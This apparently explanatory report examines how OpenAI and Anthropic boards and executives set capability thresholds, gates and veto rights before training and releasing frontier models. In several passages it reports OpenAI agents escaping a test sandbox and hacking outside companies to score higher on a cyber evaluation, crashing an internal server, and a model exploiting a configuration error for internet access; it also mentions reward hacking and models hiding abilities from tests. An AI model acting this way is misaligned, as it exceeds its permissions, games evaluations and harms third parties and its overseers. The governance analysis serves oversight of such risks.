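# How executives and boards of AI companies put risk controls ahead of capability

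## What it means to set risk controls before building a more capable model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models in stages that take months and cost very large sums. Before each stage, the company decides whether to continue. It also has to decide what it will refuse to build and what protections a model needs during training and use. It can make these decisions about risk before it builds a model or wait until it sees what the model can do.

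Setting risk controls before building a more capable model is partly a technical choice, but mostly a matter of corporate governance, meaning the rules and habits by which executives and directors run a company and answer for it. AI companies have published policies on this since 2023, and lawmakers in California and the European Union later addressed it.

### The life of a frontier model

Training a model takes many thousands of specialised chips. A company orders the chips, and the data-centre space to house them, long before it can test what the finished model is able to do. This order is one of its largest financial commitments. The chips are not dangerous in themselves, but investors and staff will expect the company to use them.

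The next stage is initial training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data to predict what follows. This process, called a training run, often lasts weeks or months and uses most of the model's computing budget. The model does little except predict at this stage, so it has few ways to do damage. However, the run produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so anyone who steals a copy of them has the model.

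In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Many of the tasks involve running code or using other software, so the model now acts as well as predicts. It can also learn to get a high score without achieving the result its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, and it often begins before any public release. This use can be heavy. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were producing more than three days of research output for every day that its human researchers worked. A model used this way works inside the company's own code and infrastructure, where an error or a hostile act could affect the systems that contain it.

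Release gives access to the model to customers and to anyone who wants to misuse it. It also brings in the income that pays for the chips. The public sees this stage and few of the others, but by then the company has spent most of the money and has been running the model for some time.

Protections can follow the same stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed computing environments, or sandboxes, for models under research. For internal deployment it adds close monitoring and tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. After release, the concern widens to include misuse and misalignment at scale.

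OpenAI learned from an incident during testing that controls matter early in development. On 21 July 2026, it revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents, which were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, then hacked into at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. No rule about releases would have prevented the damage, because it happened during a test.

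### Controls, gates and decision rights

A risk control is any rule or measure that limits risk, including restrictions on what a company may build and safeguards on what it has built. Safeguards are technical or operational measures such as monitoring, isolation and filters against misuse.

Many controls depend on a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, for example, it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A High model needs security controls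 during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

A threshold has no effect until somebody acts on it, and a gate is meant to make sure that somebody does. It is a point at which work stops until a named person or body approves the next step on stated evidence. The recognised authority to approve, refuse or delay that step is called a decision right. If nobody has the right to refuse, the gate cannot prevent the next step.

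OpenAI added gates of this kind in 2026. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said it had introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its model Astra before broader internal deployment. Later in September, OpenAI turned to an earlier stage, training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for a Chinese financial news site, that the reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at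 the time and called full safety cases an aspiration.

### Two orders of work

A company that sets its controls first writes down, before starting a large training run, which abilities would trigger stronger protection, who would then decide what to do, and which safeguards must be working by then. It also pays for the controls in advance. If it instead trains the model first and testing reveals a worrying ability, it has to design its response while the model is already on its servers and perhaps in use by staff.

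Few companies follow either order completely, but Anthropic has offered an example close to setting controls first. In October 2024 it published plans for the safeguards it would need at ASL-3, its next safety tier, aimed particularly at models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The plans, which remain on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe four layers: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters. Anthropic's teams were already building these safeguards, but the company called the descriptions non-binding, so they show preparation more than a firm limit.

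OpenAI set only some of its risk controls for Astra in advance. Its April 2025 framework said that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework did not include those safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capability. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described stronger isolation and wider monitoring that it had begun to put in place since the July incident, and said it would revise the framework. Before the incident, it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. By early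 September it was rolling out Astra, which Fortune identified as the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

The company did pause reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and keep its largest planned run on hold, and it was open about the delays. The written threshold probably helped, since people could use it in August to judge what the evidence about Astra meant. But the company put much of the protection in place only after the ability it was meant to guard against had appeared.

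### Why the order matters

Safeguards for a powerful model take time to build. After the July incident, OpenAI had to examine its research workloads one by one, and in mid-August it reported that a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure environments. The new monitoring system needed computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it checked (inference means running a model rather than training it). It also needs staff, who have 30 minutes after the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A company that starts finding computing capacity and training staff only when the dangerous ability appears must either wait until the safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The faster capabilities grow, the earlier it has to start.

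Waiting is also harder once a company has spent money on the model. The company can calculate what a pause would cost, but can't be sure it would prevent any harm. People tend to continue with a project because of what they have already spent on it, which organisational researchers call escalation of commitment.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported, from OpenAI's own figures, that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August finding, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. Stopping one model may cost less than it appears to, because the chips have other uses, and executives should then find it easier to do. Or the pressure to use expensive equipment may move to models with lighter restrictions. One week at one company is not enough to settle which reading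 is right, but in either case restricting a single model does not limit the company's total effort.

The remaining reason, illustrated by the July incident, is that some harm can occur during training and testing. A company whose only serious check comes before release leaves these stages unguarded. Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that thieves could steal a company's research discoveries even if it never deployed a dangerous model. Westover also compares waiting until deployment to a driver heading for a cliff who waits until the edge to brake, even though the brakes may turn out to be weaker than expected.

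Westover's second objection also applies to early gates. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers under commercial pressure may approve weak arguments and let the company proceed. Moving the gate earlier leaves more room to act on bad news but does not improve the evidence.

A company also cannot plan everything in advance. After one year under its first policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility, partly because it could not confidently predict how much more capable a model would become between tests. Developers also learn what dangerous behaviour looks like by studying real models. These are good reasons to leave the details of a filter or a sandbox open, but much weaker reasons to put off settling who decides, what result stops the work, or whether there is a budget for safeguards, since none of that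 depends on seeing the model first.

### The people involved

The chief executive divides the company's money and computing power among projects and usually makes the final decision on whether to train or release a model. A safety officer, whose title varies by company, oversees testing, assembles the evidence and recommends what to do. The safety officer normally works for the chief executive.

The board of directors stands above both. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves strategy and the largest spending. Its members have legal duties to the company. Most directors work part-time and rely on management for information. Many boards therefore give a difficult subject to a committee of a few directors, who meet more often on it and can ask for more detail. Boards do not usually approve individual engineering projects, so a training run may never come before the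 directors unless a written rule requires it.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision and provides the resources. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic has an additional body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. According to Anthropic, the trust has also had authority since April 2026 to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

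### From voluntary policies to law

A frontier safety framework is a document that links thresholds, safeguards and decisions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which created the Safety Advisory Group.

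In May 2024 the idea spread beyond the first few companies when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess risk before deployment and "as appropriate, before and during training", and to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. They also promised to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

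By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies. METR found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. These figures count written conditions, which can be strict or loose. Companies also revise their policies often. Anthropic's had reached its eighth version by May 2026, after a comprehensive rewrite in February.

Meanwhile, the frameworks had begun to enter law. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the European Union, companies can use a code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act. Those that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

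In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) responded to these requirements with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document's risk processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might evade oversight. OpenAI governs training mainly through the older framework, which it wrote for itself. In September, with the new laws in place, Lehane still wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

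## Deciding who can stop training or a release

At OpenAI and Anthropic, management makes the ordinary decisions about training and release. The companies differ in who else has to agree, who can overrule management, and how soon anyone outside management finds out.

### The choices behind a decision right

Usually the team that wants the next step proposes it and an executive decides. Some people may hold a veto, so the step cannot go ahead without their agreement, and others may only learn of the decision afterwards. An adviser has no veto, even if the chief executive follows the advice every time. A board that can reverse a decision has more power than an adviser, but it has to hear of the decision and act in time. Reversing a release is especially hard, because customers and attackers may already have used the model.

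Companies also need a rule for what happens when nobody responds. A committee that is busy or badly informed in effect approves work if the default is to continue until somebody objects, and delays it if the work must wait for a signature.

Who the safety officer reports to affects how freely the officer can object. An officer who reports only to the chief executive depends on the chief executive for a budget, a salary and a job. This arrangement keeps the officer close to daily decisions, but it works least well when the officer thinks the chief executive is wrong. Banks often have the chief risk officer report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive. The board can then also insist on approving any dismissal.

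A veto can cover training, internal deployment and release, or release alone. Release is the easiest to cover because it happens on a set date and the test results are ready beforehand. A training run produces evidence as it proceeds, so a veto over training is of little use unless its holder can stop a run partway through.

### How OpenAI divides the decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff compile one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads both. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose conditions. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and accepts any remaining risk.

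The group is a weak check on that person. Management appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Management can also make decisions without the group taking part, since OpenAI wrote into the framework that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". This has a reasonable purpose, because a group that failed to meet could otherwise delay an urgent fix, but it also lets a chief executive go ahead before the group has reported. In the framework, OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favours conditions on a launch over a refusal.

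The board is the stronger check. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until management had dealt with its concerns. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, so he no longer helps review his own decisions there. At that stage, the committee's powers rested on a board resolution, which the board could presumably have changed.

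### What California and Delaware obtained

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit later controlled a commercial business. When the company proposed to end that control, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI revised its plan to keep the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object.

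The most unusual condition limits what directors may consider on safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors of the commercial company to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. Revenue lost to a delay is therefore not a proper reason for a director to vote for a release.

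In practice a director may never need to give a commercial reason for a release. The mission is broad, so a director could reach the same vote by arguing that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead and leave humanity worse off. The rule probably improves the discussion, since management has to justify a release in terms of safety, but it doesn't determine the outcome. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues.

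Under the agreements, the committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter cannot sit on the commercial board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee, but Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had.

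The agreement makes the committee's powers harder to remove quietly. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes under the agreement go to a court in San Francisco. However, the attorney general has no stated right to veto such a change.

The commercial company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. If the company breaches the contract, a court may award money instead of ordering it to comply, and money would be little help after a dangerous release. As a fallback, the nonprofit can remove the commercial company's directors, all of whom it appoints.

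If the nonprofit used this fallback to overrule the company, its directors would largely be overruling themselves. When the agreements took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board, including the other three members of the safety committee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that under these conditions "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

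Some overlap is useful because directors who serve on both boards know the business and depend less on summaries that management prepares for outsiders. The agreements require these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board. But training does not remove a conflict of interest, and the attorneys general evidently wanted more distance between the boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the commercial board. OpenAI had a year to comply.

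Ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards and nobody to the nonprofit board alone. Both ran companies that were OpenAI customers. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board and became a non-voting observer on the commercial board. His appointment, close to the deadline, gave OpenAI two nonprofit-only directors, the minimum that Delaware had set.

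### How Anthropic divides the decision

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Company experts first write a Risk Report on Anthropic's models. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

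The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after management has made it. They receive the criticism as well as the conclusion, which should help them ask good questions, but the procedure does not require the company to wait for their response.

The timetable adds to the delay because Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model. If Anthropic starts using a significant new model internally between reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. When the policy calls for outside reviewers, they receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. A critical review can therefore influence the company's next decision more easily than the one under review, though Anthropic has said it may later require outside review before the decision.

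The exception is a decision to go ahead that depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what others already create, is small. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, so each has a veto.

Requiring approval when marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision is sensible, because a company can too easily excuse its own conduct by pointing to its rivals. However, the requirement's effect depends heavily on who judges whether marginal risk played that role. The policy does not assign this judgement separately, but it gives questions of interpretation in general to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two people whose decision would need approval, and so may also decide whether approval is necessary.

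The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. The job includes checking major contracts against the policy, overseeing whether safety work has enough resources, and approving or refusing relevant development and deployment decisions. But the policy has no rule on whom the officer reports to, who can dismiss the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Requiring the officer's signature as a second approval is a much weaker check if the chief executive can replace the officer.

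### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust's main power is choosing members of Anthropic's board. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can appoint and remove four of the board's seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

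The founders' share is a bare majority, so if they vote together, they win an ordinary shareholder vote even when every other shareholder opposes them. This became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. New investors cannot outvote the founders, whether they want faster releases or more caution.

The four directors chosen by the Trust can outvote the founders' three. A board majority can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, so the Trust has an indirect way to remove one. Outside the marginal-risk cases, however, the trustees have no stated power to halt a training run or a release themselves. They would have to persuade or replace their directors, and all four would then have to vote together, because a single defection would give the other side the majority.

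The structure also depends on the trustees' judgement. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees. Those trustees may understand the company's mission, or they may be inclined to trust its founders, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

Frazier also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives that decision to the chief executive and the officer, but the policy is voluntary. The board can amend it after consulting the Trust and does not need the Trust's consent.

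### Powers over training are weaker than powers over release

Arranged by type of decision, the written powers at the two companies look like this:

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chief executive or delegate decides. Development must halt at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards. The safety committee oversees development but has no express power to halt a run. | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. |
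| Internal deployment | Chief executive or delegate decides. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. | The same two people decide. The next Risk Report reviews significant decisions made since the last one. |
| Release | Chief executive or delegate decides. The safety committee can halt it. | The same two people decide. The board and Trust normally hear afterwards. |
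| Going ahead mainly because marginal risk is small | No separate approval by the board. The company must publicly acknowledge any lowering of its safeguards. | The board and the Trust must both approve. |
| Changing the framework itself | Safety Advisory Group recommends. Chief executive or delegate decides. | Chief executive and officer propose. The board approves after consulting the Trust. |

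It is unclear whether OpenAI's committee can stop a training run. The California agreement gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" and lets it require measures to reduce risk, which could include pausing a run. But the agreement explicitly mentions halting only releases. The contract between the nonprofit and the commercial company may be clearer, but OpenAI has not published it. If the committee wanted to stop a training run against management's wishes, it might first have to establish that it had the authority to do so.

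Management can stop training when it wants to. After its August pause, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models when a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart in October. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay, but they cannot show whether anyone could have stopped training against management's wishes.

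Sometimes staff well below the executives and board make the decision. On 27 June, before the July incident, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity by its agents to the cybersecurity evaluation. According to Not For Private Gain, they advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

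For those ten days, a decision with serious consequences depended on the advice of people who have no formal role under the Preparedness Framework. A veto for the directors or the chief executive would have helped only if the responders had referred the question to them. OpenAI's later training guidelines come closer to addressing this problem because they let any one reviewer stop a run, but all the reviewers they name are company managers.

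### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

A board's formal power over a chief executive can also fail in practice. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

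People still disagree about why OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. The board cited a lack of candour, and an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision. But O'Brien connects the internal divisions behind the dismissal to wider accusations that OpenAI had strayed from its mission and was rushing products to market. These accounts are partly compatible, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them will struggle to oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them. If the review is right, however, the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, and the episode is not proof that such an attempt would fail.

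The episode is better evidence about dismissal as a means of control. The directors had the legal authority to remove the chief executive and used it, but for the decision to last, they also needed employees to keep working and investors to keep supporting the company. The brief public explanation may have made this harder, because it gave employees little reason to put aside their loyalty to Altman.

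Employees and investors would find a two-week delay to a release, with written reasons, far easier to accept than the loss of a chief executive. A body that can only order such a delay may therefore have more usable power than one that can only dismiss the chief executive. This is a reason for some concern about Anthropic's Trust, whose influence in ordinary cases depends on replacing people.

### Ethics boards and separate lines of risk oversight

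Some researchers have proposed that AI companies set up ethics boards to advise directors and managers on ethical questions or monitor how they handle them. These boards can be internal. Google DeepMind, for example, has used an internal Responsibility and Safety Council to recommend whether a model should proceed, and a separate council for extreme risks. Employees on an internal council know the work and can get information easily, but they depend on management, which can overrule or close the council.

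An external board is more independent, but the company may ignore it. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and closed it about a week later, after protests over its membership. In 2022 nine members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Resigning attracts attention, but members who resign can no longer challenge the company from inside.

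Companies can make an outside body's decisions binding. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, rules on Facebook and Instagram posts under a contract, and Meta funds it several years ahead through a trust. But its decisions are about individual posts, and a wrong ruling can usually be corrected. A binding vote on a frontier model would mean little unless the outside board had confidential test results and people who could interpret them, often within days.

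A more conventional proposal is to separate the people who take risks from those who check the risks. A chief risk officer assesses risk independently of the product teams and gives the assessment to a committee of directors, while internal auditors test whether the system works. The auditors report to the board so that managers cannot quietly suppress findings about themselves.

OpenAI has already agreed with California to have an Audit and Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review does not assess whether its decisions were good. An auditor of this kind cannot stop a model, but can tell directors that the company released one without the required approval. Anthropic still lacks a written reporting line from the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board,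 which would be easy to add.

### One accountable executive or an independent veto

There are good arguments for leaving the decision with one executive. The chief executive can move staff and computing power to fix a problem, while a committee can only ask for this. It is also clear who is responsible if the decision is wrong. When several people must approve a step, each may check it less carefully because the others are checking too. A body that can only refuse may refuse too often, since the public is more likely to notice a harmful release than the benefits lost when a model is delayed. Part-time directors, perhaps with few staff of their own, may also be poor judges of technical evidence.

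But the chief executive also has to answer for revenue and the cost of idle chips, both of which are reasons not to pause. Holding the chief executive accountable afterward works when the company can repair the damage, but works badly for a stolen model or a biological weapon. It also assumes that the board can dismiss a chief executive who decides wrongly, which is doubtful after the events at OpenAI in 2023.

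It is better to make one executive responsible for every decision to go ahead and to give a separate committee the power to refuse. The executive then cannot blame the committee for a bad release, because the committee never orders one. OpenAI's rules for releases already work roughly this way. They would be stronger if the power to refuse clearly covered training and large-scale internal use, and if most of the committee's members did not also sit on the commercial board. Anthropic could adopt a similar arrangement by requiring the Trust's approval for more than just the cases that depend on marginal risk.

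A veto over training would have to work differently from a veto over release. Directors who meet every few weeks cannot supervise a training run, so they would have to authorise a full-time official to pause it on their behalf. Needless delay would be less likely if each pause had a short time limit, after which the committee had to either confirm the pause and give reasons or let the work resume.

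There is little evidence that this arrangement works. Kolter has testified that his committee formally asked for two delays and met no pushback. That is encouraging, but it also means the committee has not yet had to stop a chief executive who was determined to continue.

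## Writing the limits before the capability arrives

A committee that can refuse a training run also needs to know when to refuse one. If its members first discuss this when a finished model is up for approval, they have to weigh the risk and the revenue together. Directors can avoid some of that pressure by approving limits months earlier, before any product depends on them.

Leaders need to settle six things in a written limit: which harms it covers, how much risk of those harms they will accept, what ability in a model would bring the company near that risk, which safeguards must then be working, what evidence counts, and what happens if the evidence is missing. A company worried about attacks on water supplies, for instance, might accept no more than a 1% chance a year that its models enable one. It could set its threshold at a model that can break into a realistic copy of a water plant's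 control system without human help. It would keep any such model in an isolated environment, hire outside testers to try to get past the safeguards, and stop training if their report was late.

### Choosing the harms

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people dying or suffering grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The higher threshold keeps executives' attention on the worst cases, but a model could cause a disaster by any ordinary standard without reaching it.

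OpenAI fully tracks a risk area, with thresholds, only if it meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and tests must be able to track the ability behind it. The testing condition is the most questionable, because a danger that nobody can yet measure gets no threshold, however serious it is. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, including models that hide their abilities during tests and models that undermine their own safeguards, on a second list for further research.

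Leaders can also take a harm off the list. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, arguing that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions and did not fit the definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that society could not cope with persuasion at the level OpenAI had once called Critical, and that companies should track risks long before they become problems. A year later OpenAI brought back a version of the subject, as "harmful manipulation", in the document for regulators. But it calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it, so persuasion still has no firm limit that could stop a training run.

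Anthropic's thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of research. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the field in which Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model. Directors at either company could reasonably ask why the other company's list differs from their own.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

Once leaders have named a harm, they have to decide what likelihood of it they will accept. This is their risk tolerance. A capability threshold describes what a model can do rather than what might happen in the world.

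*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends expressing risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. A tolerance of 100 expected deaths a year, for example, would allow a one-in-ten yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people, or a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of one that kills ten million. Many people would not accept these as equivalent, so a board using this method probably needs a separate limit for the worst outcomes.

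When severity is hard to quantify, a company can describe a scenario in words and limit only its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If ten companies each reached that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 65%. A limit for society as a whole would therefore have to be divided among the companies.

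The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process. Until regulators do, they want developers to write down their own figures and consult the public about them. A company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, but outsiders usually can't tell what that level is.

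To apply a tolerance from day to day, a company pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control. The measure of risk might be a set of hacking tasks. Experts could estimate which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. The measure of control might be how often a safeguard contains the model. For a given tolerance, each level of ability requires a minimum level of control, and Campos and colleagues would have the company pause development if it could not reach that minimum. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. A company may therefore be able to stay within its tolerance only by limiting how capable its models become.

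These calculations depend on poor data. Aircraft engineers know how often many parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks that used frontier models. Attackers also change their methods when safeguards improve. Companies would have to rely heavily on expert estimates, and experts can share the same mistaken assumptions. If a scenario has five steps and the experts underestimate the probability of each by half, the final figure will be too low by a factor of 32. The company would also be estimating its own risk, and it would have a strong interest in a low estimate.

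Companies have mostly set these limits in words rather than numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its document for regulators refers to acceptable levels of risk and appropriate safety margins without quantifying either. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version for leaving out how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair because a filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could both satisfy the wording. Google DeepMind (2025) explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable, and Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Those explanations are useful, but the same company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

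A rough number would still help, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement. If the head of safety puts the yearly chance of a scenario at 2% and the directors had assumed 0.01%, they can discover the disagreement before the run starts. The board could ask several people for independent estimates and base its decision on the higher ones.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A capability threshold turns a broad worry into something that staff can look for in a model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. It defines the levels separately for each field:

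| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
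| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
| Effect on development | OpenAI must have strong security controls, but can continue | OpenAI must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| Effect on release | OpenAI must have adequate safeguards first | OpenAI must have adequate safeguards first |

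Only the Critical level can therefore stop a model's development as well as its release. At the High level, OpenAI can keep making the model more capable while it prepares safeguards for customer use.

As the halt is worded, OpenAI has to stop only until it has *specified* the safeguards, which it could do in a document within days. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a document should not be enough. A clearer rule would allow development to resume only when the safeguards were working and someone had tested them.

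The High threshold can also serve as a warning that Critical is approaching. OpenAI uses it this way for AI self-improvement. By the time a model reaches High, the company expects to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. It has also promised to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

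Some thresholds give little warning. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI's models make a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The company could therefore build several new generations before it met the condition for stopping. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator and also lists an earlier one, a research agent better than human scientists.

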